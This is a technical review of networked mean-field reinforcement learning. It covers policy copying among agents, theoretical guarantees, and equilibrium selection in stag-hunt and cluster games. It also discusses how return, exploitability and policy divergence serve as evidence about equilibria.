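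Before each step, every agent counts the others in the cells it can see. It sends these counts to its neighbours and uses theirs to fill in cells it can't see. It then assumes that any uncounted agents are spread evenly over the cells for which it has no count. This requires it to know the size of the population.

Suppose there are 100 agents in ten cells. One agent can see four cells, which contain 30, 10, 0 and 0 agents. It assumes that the other 60 are spread evenly over the remaining six cells, with ten in each. A neighbour then reports that two of those cells contain 45 and 5 agents. That leaves ten agents, so the agent estimates that there are 2.5 in each of the last four cells. Its estimate for the most crowded cell has risen from 10% of the population to the correct 45%.

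Agents exchange only their counts and estimate the missing ones afterwards, so they don't pass on guesses as observations. If an agent can see only some of the occupants of a cell, agents instead exchange lists of individual identities to avoid counting anyone twice. They then spread the missing agents over all the cells, including cells they have already counted.

Real sensors would produce errors even for nearby cells. Benjamin and Abate suggest averaging several agents' counts to reduce these errors, and using the previous estimate to better guess where the missing agents are.

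### Evolution and population-based training

Copying policies according to a score resembles natural selection, with the score as the measure of fitness. Roboticists already use similar methods in swarms, such as *distributed embodied evolution*, in which robots run evolutionary algorithms while they work and send their control parameters to nearby robots. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2024) gives robots that continuously learn from one another through local messages as an example of social learning. Benjamin and Abate's agents produce new policies by reinforcement learning, whereas an evolutionary algorithm would typically use random mutation.

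*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) models robots that compare their performance with their neighbours' and tend to copy neighbours that do better. When policies are neural networks, many different sets of parameters can produce nearly the same behaviour. The paper suggests that this could slow social learning, because many of the differences between neighbours' networks would not affect performance, though it may also give learners more routes to a good policy.

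*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a very similar method, *population-based training*. It trains many neural networks at once and regularly measures how well each performs. A network that performs badly copies the parameters of a better one, along with its training settings, such as the learning rate. The method then changes those settings slightly and continues training. It needs no central process to direct it. Benjamin and Abate's agents copy policies but do not copy or change training settings.

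Jaderberg and colleagues show with a two-learner example how copying can combine improvements. Each learner has two numbers, both starting at 0.9, and tries to bring them to zero. The score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One learner's training changes only its first number, and the other's changes only its second. Working alone, each ends with a score of about 0.4. If the first learner brings its first number to zero and the second learner then copies both of the first learner's numbers, the second can bring the remaining number to zero and reach the maximum score of 1.2. Similarly, a networked agent keeps improving a policy it has copied from a neighbour, and others can then copy the result.

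In that example, the value of a pair of numbers doesn't depend on how many learners hold it. In a coordination game, however, a policy's return can rise as more agents adopt it, so copying can change the values that the scores are meant to estimate.

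## What has been proved about copying, and when it favours the better equilibrium

Copying makes agents more alike, and it can also replace poor policies with better ones. Benjamin and Abate proved results about the benefit of the first effect in 2023 and added one about the second in 2026. None of these results guarantees that a population will reach the better of two equilibria. Economists who study imitation have found conditions under which it will. One of the most important is that agents can see the payoffs of others they don't interact with.

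### A guarantee that survives random copying

The 2023 results build on a guarantee for independent learners by Yardim and colleagues, which limits how far an agent's policy will be from the equilibrium policy on average. To measure the distance between two policies, you take the state where they differ most and add up the differences in their action probabilities. This gives a number between 0 and 2. The expected distance from equilibrium is at most

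$$\varepsilon + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

The first part, $\varepsilon$, shrinks with each iteration. An ideal update, without sampling error, multiplies the distance between any two policies by at most $L$, which must be below 1. Reaching a given $\varepsilon$ takes $\log(8/\varepsilon)/\log(1/L)$ iterations, so if $L$ is 0.9, reaching an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 takes 64. The second part comes from treating $N$ agents as an infinite crowd, and more training doesn't reduce it.

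Benjamin and Abate first show that the same guarantee holds if agents exchange policies and choose among them at random. Every agent's policy met the limit before the exchange, and choosing at random doesn't make the outcome worse on average. Random copying might even help a little, because it leaves some agents with identical policies.

### Why it helps to be alike

Suppose the agents favour policies with higher scores, but the scores, like ID numbers, have nothing to do with quality. One agent's policy then spreads because of its score, regardless of its quality. Benjamin and Abate prove that the limit on the error in this case is higher than the limit for central-agent learning and lower than the limit for independent learners.

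Copying helps here because differing policies bias each agent's estimates of the Q-function. In the target task, for example, an agent's policy might lead to the northern target while 60% of the population heads south. The agent then learns what the northern target is worth with 40% of the population there, but if everyone followed its policy, the whole population would be there. An equilibrium pairs a policy with the distribution of agents that the policy produces, so the agent is learning values for the wrong distribution. A central-agent population avoids this error because everyone always has the same policy.

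The proof expresses the limit as a sum of three terms:

$$2L^{K} + \frac{\chi}{1-L} + \xi\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} L^{K-k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k].$$

Here $K$ is the number of iterations, $\chi$ and $\xi$ are constants, and $\Delta_k$ is the policy divergence at iteration $k$, summed over the agents, not averaged. The first two terms are the same for all three kinds of learner. The third is zero for a central-agent population and largest for independent learners. Copying reduces it by leaving fewer distinct policies in the population. Older divergence has less weight. At $L = 0.9$, divergence from ten iterations earlier has about a third of the weight of the most recent divergence.

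These are upper limits on the error, so a smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller. They do identify one way copying can help even when agents can't tell good policies from bad ones.

### How many rounds it takes

More communication rounds bring the networked limit closer to the central agent's. Let $C$ be the number of rounds per iteration and $d$ the diameter of the communication network. If the links stay fixed during the exchange, every agent is connected to every other through some chain of links, and the adoption temperature is close to zero, the share of the gap that remains is approximately

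$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{d}\right)^{C} \ \text{ for } C < d, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for } C \ge d.$$

For a network with a diameter of 5, this gives:

| Communication rounds | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 0% |

The sudden drop at the end arises because the formula combines an approximation with an exact result. It assumes that each round removes about a fifth of the remaining divergence, but the policy with the highest score is certain to reach everyone within five rounds. In a chain of six agents with the highest score at one end, the number of agents without that policy falls by one each round, from five to zero, so the real decline in this case is steady. If the highest score starts near the middle, three rounds are enough.

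When every agent can hear every other, the diameter is 1 and a single round closes the whole gap. If agents move and the network is connected only over several rounds, Benjamin and Abate replace $d$ with a larger number. For example, if the links take three rounds to connect everyone and the combined network has a diameter of 2, the number is 6. At higher temperatures, agents don't always choose the highest score, so the gap closes only gradually over more rounds.

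### The assumption of a single equilibrium

All these theorems assume that the game has only one equilibrium, so they can't be used to predict which of several a population will reach. The assumption is hard to remove because the proofs require each ideal update to bring any two policies closer together. An ideal update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when it is an equilibrium policy. If there were two such policies, the distance between them would stay the same after an update, which would violate the condition that $L$ is below 1. A further theorem, which limits how much a policy can change between iterations, also depends on the assumption because its proof places both the old and the new policy near the single equilibrium.

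The theoretical algorithm adds a small bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, which helps meet the conditions but can move the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, enough randomness can remove the good equilibrium, as in the earlier example where hunters mostly chose hare. Benjamin and Abate set the bonus to zero in their experiments and note that games without it generally have more than one equilibrium.

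The test games have multiple equilibria. Benjamin counts one best equilibrium for each cell in the cluster task, or 64 on an 8×8 grid, and one for each of the four targets in the target task. Both tasks also have many worse equilibria, in which the population splits between places. In the cluster task, it can even spread over the entire grid. By Benjamin's formula, 250 agents spread evenly over 64 cells would each earn about 0.25 a step, compared with 1 if they all shared a cell.

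Benjamin and Abate suggest that networked and central agents may do better than independent ones in these tasks because they can settle together on one of the many equilibria. This explanation of the experiments is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

The experiments also use the replay buffer, which the proofs don't cover. Benjamin still expects central-agent learners to do at least as well as networked ones, and networked ones at least as well as independent ones, because differing policies would bias the estimates with or without a buffer. On this account, a networked population can beat a central agent only if its scores contain information about quality.

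### Choosing from many updates

In the 2026 paper, Benjamin and Abate prove that networked populations can improve faster than central-agent ones. Write $I(\pi)$ for the way the population is distributed over time when everyone follows $\pi$, so that $V(\pi, I(\pi))$ is the return an agent gets from $\pi$ when everyone else follows it too. The theorem compares the policy that a networked population adopts after an update with the policy that a central agent would have sent out:

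$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi^{\text{net}}, I(\pi^{\text{net}}))\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi^{\text{cent}}, I(\pi^{\text{cent}}))\big].$$

The theorem requires the networked agents to end the exchange with a single shared policy. It also requires their scores to rank policies by the return each would give if everyone followed it. Benjamin adds that if policies depend on the mean field, the agents must estimate it accurately.

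In the proof, the expected score of a central agent's updated policy equals the population's average. Networked agents are more likely to adopt policies with higher scores, so the policy they end up sharing has an above-average expected score. Since the scores rank the policies correctly, the shared policy's expected return is also above average.

If three policies have scores of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, a central agent's policy has an expected score of 2.5. If the networked population settles on one of the three with the probabilities given by the adoption rule, its expected score is about 2.79 at a temperature of 0.5, almost 3.0 at 0.1, and barely above 2.5 at 100.

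The argument is clearest when the temperature is close to zero, because the policy with the highest score then always wins. At higher temperatures, an agent's place in the network also matters. If one agent is linked to all the others, and they are linked only to that agent, its policy starts with an advantage even if its score is poor.

Most of the experiments have only one communication round, so the agents often don't end up with a single policy. Benjamin says the comparison with a central agent would then depend on how heavily the task rewards agreement. Less connected populations usually had a smaller advantage over central agents, which fits the theory.

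Unlike the 2023 theorems, this one doesn't need the equilibrium to be unique. It also compares policies by the return they give when everyone follows them. In the stag hunt, that return is 9 if everyone hunts stag and 7 if everyone hunts hare, so copying would favour stag, the better equilibrium, if the scores ranked policies correctly. But the agents measure their scores while the population is still following a mixture of policies.

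### When the scores are in the wrong order

Suppose a large population plays Aumann's stag hunt and each hunter's score is its average payoff against all the others. If 60% hunt stag, a stag hunter scores 9 × 0.6, or 5.4, and a hare hunter scores 8 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.4, or 7.6. The hare policy scores higher, even though hunters would score more if everyone followed the stag policy.

| Share hunting stag | Score for stag | Score for hare | What copying spreads |
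|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.4 | 7.6 | Hare |
| 80% | 7.2 | 7.8 | Hare |
| 90% | 8.1 | 7.9 | Stag |

Stag hunters score higher only when they make up more than seven-eighths of the population, the same threshold as for best responses. Copying therefore takes this population to the same equilibrium as best responses would, and it can do so quickly. If every hunter hears every other and the temperature is 1, one round of copying reduces the share of stag hunters from 60% to 14%. After the hunters measure their scores again, a second round reduces it to less than 0.1%.

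A central agent would do better here. If it is an arbitrary member of the population, it has a 60% chance of hunting stag, and then everyone switches to stag and gets 9. Otherwise everyone gets 7. The expected return is 8.2, compared with 7 for a networked population that always copies the highest score. The theorem's inequality is reversed because the scores no longer meet its condition.

Benjamin and Abate recognise that the scores may rank some policies wrongly. They argue that copying should get worse only gradually as the scores become less accurate, because better policies will still tend to spread if they are more likely to score well. This argument works for random errors, such as those from lucky starting positions, which tend to average out over a longer evaluation. It doesn't help with the stag hunt, where a longer evaluation would measure the 5.4 and the 7.6 more precisely and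 make the agents more certain to copy hare. A high temperature would slow the spread of hare without reversing it.

Copying is less risky in the target task. If 60% of the agents are at the northern target and 40% at the southern one, the policy of staying north scores higher. Either policy would score the same if everyone followed it, so the scores exaggerate the difference, but copying the northern policy does no harm and ends the split. Benjamin expects communication to help in this task for much the same reason, by spreading the policy that leads to the most popular target.

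The result could be different if one target were better. Suppose the southern target gave twice the reward for the same number of agents. With 40% of the population there, its reward would be 0.8 per step against 0.6 at the northern target, and copying would spread the better policy. With only 30% there, the rewards would be 0.6 and 0.7, and copying would spread the worse one. Copying by score therefore gives the better equilibrium an advantage in this game, but leads to it only if more than a third of the population starts at the better target.

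### Imitation with random partners

In the stag hunt, stag hunters' scores understate the 9 they would get if everybody hunted stag, because they spend much of their time with hare hunters. If stag hunters mostly met each other, their scores would be closer to 9. Economists have studied two ways this can happen, through chance meetings and through local groups.

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, studied populations in which agents meet at random and adjust their strategies according to the average payoff each strategy has actually earned. As mistakes become rare, these populations settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even if the other equilibrium is risk-dominant. Kandori, Mailath and Rob had earlier found that populations in which each agent in effect plays everyone settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium,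 even if the other is payoff-dominant.

To see why, suppose 100 hare hunters pair off at random each period, and two of them hunt stag by mistake. If those two are paired with each other, they get 9 each while everyone else gets 7. Stag then has the higher average payoff, so everyone who copies the more successful action will hunt stag next period. If each hunter makes a mistake once in a hundred periods, this will happen about once in 500 periods. If everyone played everyone instead, the two stag hunters would average only 0.09 each, and nobody would copy them.

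Going back to hare is much harder. Stag hunters who meet each other still get 9, so a few mistakes hardly lower stag's average payoff. Hare can have the higher average only if at least 11 of the 100 hunters choose it, with each of them meeting a stag hunter. The number of mistakes needed rises with population size, while two are always enough to leave the hare equilibrium.

*On the Evolution of Cooperation in General Games of Common Interest* extends the result to games with more actions, provided one outcome is better for everyone than all the others. The paper also reports that convergence is fairly fast whatever the population size.

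These populations reach the better equilibrium because their scores are noisy. When two stag hunters happen to be paired, each gets the score that everyone would get if the whole population hunted stag. Averaging each score over many partners would remove this noise, so the populations could no longer reach the better equilibrium this way.

### Seeing beyond one's own partners

On a ring, stag hunters can meet mostly each other without relying on luck. In *Contagion and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2008), agents on a network play only with their immediate neighbours, but they can also observe some agents further away, and they copy the actions of those who do well. If agents play with few enough others and information travels far enough, only the efficient action can spread from a small group to the whole population. This holds even if the other action is the better choice for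 an agent whose partners are evenly split between the two.

Picture hunters on a ring who each play with one neighbour on either side and copy whoever has the highest average payoff among those they can see. Everyone hunts hare except three hunters in a row, who hunt stag. The payoffs are:

| Hunter | Partners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Middle stag hunter | Two stag hunters | 9 |
| Outer stag hunter | One of each | 4.5 |
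| Hare hunter next to the group | One of each | 7.5 |
| Any other hare hunter | Two hare hunters | 7 |

If hunters see only their own partners, the hare hunter next to the group sees the outer stag hunter's payoff of 4.5 but not the middle one's 9, and so keeps hunting hare. The group doesn't grow, but it survives because the outer stag hunters can see the 9. If hunters can see two places in each direction, the hare hunter next to the group sees the 9 and switches to stag. The group grows by one at each end, more hunters earn a 9 that others can see, and stag hunting spreads round the ring.

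Hare hunting doesn't spread this way because no hare hunter can earn more than 8. As long as one stag hunter has stag hunters on both sides, the hunters nearby will copy it. Mistakes can eliminate every such hunter only by putting at least one hare hunter in every run of three. On a ring of 101, this takes at least 34 mistakes, while three adjacent mistakes are enough to leave the hare equilibrium. When hunters on the same ring played best responses, one mistake was enough to reach the hare equilibrium and at least 50 were needed to leave it. Copying can therefore reverse the outcome with the same game and partners.

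The same count gives the general condition. If each hunter plays with $k$ neighbours on either side, a stag hunter needs $2k$ stag-hunting partners to get the full 9, so $2k+1$ adjacent mistakes can start the spread. Removing every stag hunter with a full 9 takes at least $N/(2k+1)$ mistakes. If hunters can see $m$ places in each direction, stag therefore has the advantage when

$$m > k \quad \text{and} \quad N > (2k+1)^2.$$

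For $k = 1$ the ring needs more than 9 hunters, and for $k = 5$ it needs more than 121.

The spread also depends on hunters copying the best individual they can see. If they compared the average payoffs of the two actions instead, the hare hunter next to the group would keep hunting hare, because within the two places it can see each way, stag averages 6.75 and hare about 7.2. The networked agents' adoption rule lies between these two rules. At a temperature of 0.1, it would almost always select the policy that scored 9. At a temperature of 1, the hare hunter would switch to stag 67% of the time, but the middle stag hunter would also switch to hare about 30% of the time. A higher temperature makes a population less likely to adopt a policy that scored well by luck, but here it would also make it harder for a good policy to spread.

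### Testing the conditions

*When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) reports about 1.12 million simulations of agents on rings, run to test what happens when these conditions fail. The rings had 20 to 60 agents, who started with random actions and made mistakes between 1% and 10% of the time. In some simulations agents played with all their neighbours every period, and in others with a random selection of them. The table shows the share of time the population spent at the efficient equilibrium, counting only the time when all the agents chose the same action.

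| Condition | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see beyond their possible partners | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| The ring is large enough | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Both | 99.2% | 51.1% |

Populations that failed at least one of the conditions still spent about half of this time at the efficient equilibrium, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. More interaction made the efficient equilibrium less likely, whether agents had more neighbours or played with a larger share of them each period. When agents could see beyond their possible partners, populations spent 85.5% of the time at the efficient equilibrium if agents played with a random selection of those in range, and 63.9% if they played with all of them. This fits Robson and Vega-Redondo's result that occasional meetings help.

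Seeing further helped overall, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no further benefit once agents could see beyond the neighbours they played with. The starting point mattered a great deal, even though each simulation lasted 200,000 periods. Populations spent 74.0% of the time at the efficient equilibrium if most agents started with the efficient action, and 37.1% if most started with the other. All the simulations used the same payoffs, for which the efficient action is the better choice if a partner is more than 58% likely to use it. That makes the efficient action much less risky than in Aumann's stag hunt, so the success rates when the conditions fail may not carry over to riskier games.

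Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also describe other ways agents can reach the efficient equilibrium. In a 2014 model by Khan, agents meet random partners from the whole population, and the efficient outcome always prevails in the long run if each agent can observe at least four others. In another model, agents play with everyone, and having a long memory leads them to the efficient equilibrium.

Seeing beyond their own neighbours can also help agents in games where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group. *Imitation and the role of information in overcoming coordination failures* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2014) studied networks of agents playing minimum-effort games like the one in Blume and Ortmann's experiment. If agents can see only the neighbours they play with, inefficient conventions arise whatever the shape of the network. For example, with Blume and Ortmann's payoffs, if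 one player in a group chooses an effort of 1 and the rest choose 7, that player earns $0.70 and the others earn $0.10, so the others would copy the player who chose 1. An agent who could see another group in which everyone chose 7 and earned $1.30 would copy that group instead. Even then, the guarantee of an efficient outcome depends on the shape of the network.

Benjamin and Abate's cluster and target tasks partly resemble the ring. An agent's reward depends on how many others share its cell, but its messages can reach agents in other cells, so an agent in a small crowd can receive a policy from a larger, more successful crowd nearby. Unlike agents on the ring, these agents move, and a policy that scored well in one place may do worse in another. In a stag hunt where each payoff depended on the whole population, there would be no separate group of stag hunters earning 9 for the others to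 copy, however far the messages reached.

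## Return and exploitability as evidence about equilibria

Testing whether copying leads a population to a better equilibrium requires knowing whether the population has reached an equilibrium and how good it is. Benjamin and Abate use estimated exploitability to judge whether agents are near an equilibrium, and average return to judge how well they are doing. In a coordination game, these measures can rank the same populations in opposite orders.

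### What exploitability measures

Suppose every agent follows the policy $\pi$, and write $\mu^\pi$ for the distribution that results. The exploitability of $\pi$, the most that one agent could gain by changing its policy alone, is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\mu^\pi) - V(\pi,\mu^\pi).$$

Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, note that this gain is zero exactly when the policy and the distribution form a mean-field equilibrium.

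Exploitability is therefore zero at every equilibrium, however poor. Benjamin and Abate write that a value of zero means the population is following *the* equilibrium policy, but that is true only if the game has just one equilibrium. Magnino and colleagues tested several algorithms on a game with two beach bars, where people prefer company and an equilibrium has everyone at the same bar. Two of the algorithms found different equilibria. The researchers recommend showing the equilibrium itself, because algorithms with similar exploitability may have reached different ones.

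In that game the two bars are equally good. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) tested four standard learning algorithms on a stag hunt, where one equilibrium is better than the other. All four settled on the worse one, with exploitability close to zero.

Falling exploitability doesn't show that a population is moving toward the better equilibrium either. In a large population playing Aumann's stag hunt, where a share $p$ hunts stag, each stag hunter would gain $7-8p$ by switching to hare if $p$ is below 7/8. Exploitability, the average gain across the population, is then $p(7-8p)$. It is zero when everyone hunts hare, rises to about 1.5 when 44% hunt stag, and falls back to zero at the unstable equilibrium at 7/8. Between there and all-stag, it never exceeds about 0.03. A population moving gradually from hare to stag must therefore pass through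 a stage of high exploitability, and an algorithm that only reduced exploitability would never leave the hare equilibrium.

### A worked example: the cluster game

In Benjamin and Abate's cluster task, an agent's reward is the logarithm of the share of the population in its cell. If the agents are spread evenly across the 64 cells, each gets $\ln(1/64)$, or about −4.16, per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward adds up to ten times its value per step, so the return is −41.6. If all the agents share a cell, the reward is $\ln 1 = 0$.

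The table shows four distributions in an infinite population, before any rescaling of rewards. The exploitability figures do not account for the time it takes to move between cells.

| Distribution | Average return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over 64 cells | −41.6 | 0 |
| Split 50/50 between two cells | −6.9 | 0 |
| Split 60/40 between two cells | −6.7 | 1.6 |
| All in one cell | 0 | 0 |

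When agents are spread evenly, none gains by moving, because every other cell is just as sparsely occupied. No agent gains by moving in the 50/50 split either, because the other occupied cell is no better and the rest are empty. In the 60/40 split, agents in the larger group have a return of −5.1 and those in the smaller group −9.2. Each member of the smaller group could gain about 4.1 by joining the larger one, so the average gain over the whole population is 1.6.

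The evenly spread population looks better than the 60/40 split on exploitability alone, but its return is 35 lower and it has made no progress towards gathering.

Travel time can also make the 60/40 split an equilibrium. In a population of 250, an agent alone in a cell gets $\ln(1/250)$, or −5.5. If at least one empty cell separates the two groups, a member of the smaller group loses more reward by crossing it than it would gain by joining the larger group. Benjamin counts splits in any proportions as equilibria because entering an empty cell gives the lowest possible reward. This argument fails if the two groups are in neighbouring cells, since an agent can then move directly from one to the other.

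A finite population can also have positive exploitability where an infinite one has none. Suppose 256 agents stand still, four to a cell. An agent that moves to an adjacent cell makes a group of five, which raises its reward by 0.22 a step and its return by about 2. In an infinite population, one agent's arrival would not change the reward.

### Why exploitability can rise during learning

Now suppose the agents start evenly spread and gradually gather in one cell, while those that haven't yet arrived stay evenly spread over the other 63. The table again ignores travel time.

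| Share in the main cell | Average return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (evenly spread) | −41.6 | 0 |
| 10% | −40.5 | 17.5 |
| 30% | −35.1 | 23.1 |
| 50% | −27.6 | 20.7 |
| 70% | −18.5 | 15.0 |
| 90% | −7.4 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Return improves at every stage, but exploitability rises steeply before it falls. Benjamin and Abate explain that while the agents are dispersed, even a best response earns little because there is no crowd to join. Once a crowd forms, an agent that joins it gains a great deal, and this advantage disappears as the others join too.

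A population that is partway through learning can therefore have much higher exploitability than one that has learned nothing. Benjamin and Abate warn that independent learners sometimes have the lowest exploitability for this reason. Comparing populations at a single moment, or stopping an experiment before exploitability falls, can be misleading.

### How the experiments estimate it

Calculating exploitability exactly requires a best response, which requires a complete model of the game. Even with a model, the calculation can be too large. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exact best response with one that an agent learns through search and reinforcement learning. In small games, the resulting estimates converged to the exact values. In large games, the learned responses exploited both weak and strong opponents, including an AlphaZero agent.

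Benjamin and Abate also train an agent to look for a better response. They freeze every other agent's policy and let this agent improve its own for 40 iterations. They take the highest return it achieves and subtract the average return of all the other agents over the same period. They then restore the agent's old policy and resume normal training. The procedure takes a lot of computation, so they usually run it only on every second iteration of training. In the experiments with neural networks, the agent trains for 50 iterations, and they take its highest return from the next ten.

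A weak search makes the estimate too low. The agent improves its policy in the same small steps as in ordinary training. Suppose it starts by choosing equally between two actions, and one has an estimated return 0.3 higher than the other. At the step size from the table-based experiments, 40 iterations would raise the probability of choosing the better action only from 50% to about 56%, so the estimate would leave out most of the possible gain.

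The agent searching for a better response also learns alone, using the same method as independent learners. If that method makes little progress on a task, a population of independent learners will stay near its starting point, and the search is likely to fail too. The population can then seem close to equilibrium because the search found no better response. Benjamin and Abate acknowledge this problem and give it as one reason for also reporting return.

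Luck, by contrast, raises the estimate, because the procedure keeps only the agent's best result. Suppose the agent's policy can't be improved, so the true value is zero, but chance gives each measured return a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 40 independent measurements would be about 1.1 above the average, so the estimate would be about 1.1 too high. Taking the best of ten reduces this error to about 0.8. The errors from luck and a weak search may partly cancel out, but they won't necessarily do so.

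### When agents follow different policies

The formula assumes that all agents follow the same policy, which is always true of a central-agent population but often not of independent or networked learners. Benjamin and Abate explain that for these learners, the procedure estimates the exploitability of the other agents' combined policies. It also compares the searching agent's return with the other agents' returns rather than with its own earlier return, which matters when some agents are in better positions than others.

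In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between two distant targets, the larger group has a return of 6 and the smaller group 4, for an average of 5.2. The split is an equilibrium, so the true exploitability is zero. If the searching agent belongs to the larger group and stays there, the procedure gives 6 − 5.2, or 0.8. If it belongs to the smaller group and stays there, the procedure gives 4 − 5.2, or −1.2.

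True exploitability can't be negative, since an agent can always keep the policy it has. Benjamin reports that the estimates sometimes fall below zero and treats this as a sign of noise. The example shows that comparing agents in different positions can also produce negative values, even without noise.

*Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) defines a measure that avoids this problem. It averages the agents' possible gains, each calculated from that agent's own starting state. In the target example every gain is zero, so the average is zero. Liu and colleagues instead take the largest gain available to any single agent, which in the cluster game's 60/40 split would be 4.1 instead of 1.6. Two papers can therefore correctly report different exploitability for the same behaviour.

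### What return leaves out

A high return does not show that agents are in equilibrium. Liu and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 0.6 each and two defectors get 0.2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation has the highest total, 1.2, but either player could gain 0.4 by defecting alone. The only equilibrium, mutual defection, has a total of 0.4.

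*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) gives the general reason for the gap in large populations. Maximising everyone's average return requires accounting for how a policy changes the population distribution when everyone adopts it, while an agent choosing a best response treats that distribution as fixed. The best policy for the group therefore usually differs from the equilibrium policy. The two coincide in the cluster and target tasks, because gathering in one place gives every agent the highest possible reward, so return is better evidence of equilibrium in these tasks than in a prisoner's dilemma.

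Average return also hides differences between agents. In the cluster game, the average is −7.4 when 90% of the population has gathered in one cell and the rest are scattered, close to the −6.9 of a 50/50 split. Every agent gets −6.9 in the even split, but when 90% have gathered, those agents get about −1.1 and the scattered ones about −64. The evenly split population only has two groups left to merge, while the other has nearly finished gathering but has left a few agents very badly off.

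Return can even rise when no agent has learned anything. In one of Benjamin's tests on the cluster task, the population grows from 50 agents to 250 partway through. The independent learners' return rose at that point, which Benjamin attributes to their having more agents to share a cell with. However, the reward depends on the share of agents in a cell, and adding agents does not by itself increase that share.

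The rise probably comes from how Benjamin rescales the reward. On the rescaled range from 0 to 1, zero means an agent is alone in its cell. A lone agent makes up 1/50 of the smaller population but only 1/250 of the larger one, so the zero point moves when agents join. With rescaling, the average return of agents that wander at random rises from about 1.2 in a population of 50 to 2.7 in a population of 250. Without it, their return would fall from about −35 to −40.

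Rescaling also affects how serious a failure looks. For 250 agents, a 50/50 split scores about 8.7 out of 10. A reader who saw only that figure might think the population had almost fully gathered.

### Reading the two together

Return and exploitability are more useful together. In the table below, a high return is close to the return at the best equilibrium, and low exploitability means that a thorough search found almost no gain from deviating.

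| Return | Exploitability | What the values support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The population is at or near a good equilibrium | Everyone in one cell |
| Low | Low | It is at or near a poor equilibrium | Agents evenly spread |
| High | High | It is doing well, but some agents have a reason to change | Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Low | High | It is away from equilibrium, perhaps partway through learning | 30% gathered in one cell |

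Low exploitability is much weaker evidence of an equilibrium if the search for profitable deviations was weak. In that case, a low return shows that the population is doing badly, but not that it has settled into an equilibrium. A high return with low exploitability would still show good performance in a task like cluster, where the highest possible return is known and only full gathering achieves it.

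In Benjamin and Abate's target task, networked agents with the smallest broadcast radius ended with about the same exploitability as independent learners but a higher return. The researchers take this as a sign that communication helps agents find "preferable" equilibria. This interpretation requires both populations to be close to an equilibrium, and similar exploitability estimates don't establish that if both are noisy or well above zero. The same pattern could also appear if one population were learning faster.

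### Measuring agreement

Benjamin and Abate's third measure is policy divergence. They compare every agent's policy with that of one arbitrarily chosen agent, numbered 1, and average the distances:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi^i-\pi^1\rVert_1.$$

The proofs use the same distance, which has a maximum of 2. Suppose 60% of the agents follow one policy and 40% follow another at the maximum distance from it. The divergence is 0.8 if agent 1 is in the majority and 1.2 if it is in the minority, although the population is the same. Averaging the distance over all pairs of agents would remove this dependence on which agent is agent 1.

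The distance uses only the state with the largest difference, so agents can also score as very different when they behave alike in every state they actually visit. This may be one reason a population's return can level off while its divergence stays high, which Benjamin and Abate report especially for independent learners.

Low divergence does not guarantee coordination. If every agent follows the policy "stay at whichever target you are on", the divergence is zero, but the population may still be split between targets.

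Divergence can still help explain a poor result. Benjamin describes populations that split into separate groups and others whose members keep moving between two places. Both can produce the same 50/50 distribution and much the same return. Divergence will be high if one group has learned to stay in the north and the other in the south, but zero if all the agents share a policy of moving between the two.

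### Testing whether a group could do better

Exploitability considers only one agent changing at a time. Liu and colleagues propose *coalition exploitability*, which also considers groups that change together. For a group $S$, let $\hat a_S$ be the actions its members switch to and $a_{-S}$ the actions of everyone else. The measure is the largest average gain that any group could achieve:

$$\max_{S}\ \max_{\hat a_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(\hat a_S,a_{-S})-U_i(a)\big],$$

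where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff. In Aumann's stag hunt, two hare hunters could gain 2 each by switching together, so the hare equilibrium scores 2 and the stag equilibrium 0. In the cluster game, ignoring travel, the evenly spread equilibrium would score 41.6, the 50/50 split 6.9 and full gathering 0. Unlike ordinary exploitability, the measure separates good equilibria from poor ones in these games.

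It also allows a comparison of how large a group must be for its members to benefit from changing together. In the evenly spread cluster population, if 1% of the agents gathered in one cell, each would gain about 4.9. In a large population of hare hunters, members of a group that switched to stag would get $9c$ each, where $c$ is the group's share of the population. This is more than the 7 they had before only if the group contains over 78% of the hunters. Both equilibria have an exploitability of zero, but a small group can start to undo the even spread, while leaving the hare equilibrium requires most of the population to switch at once.

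Finding the largest gain over all groups quickly becomes impractical. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups, and each additional agent roughly doubles that number. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising coalition exploitability is computationally hard in general, although their algorithm is efficient when each agent's payoff depends on few others in a suitably simple pattern. In the cluster and target tasks, the whole population is an obvious group to check, because everyone is best off together.

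### Comparing with the best equilibrium

An experimenter who knows the best equilibrium can report how far a population's return falls short of it. The gap should be reported in the game's original units as well as in percentages. In the cluster game, a 50/50 split earns 6.9 less than full gathering in the original units. The same split earns 87% of the maximum on the rescaled measure, but that percentage would change with the number of agents.

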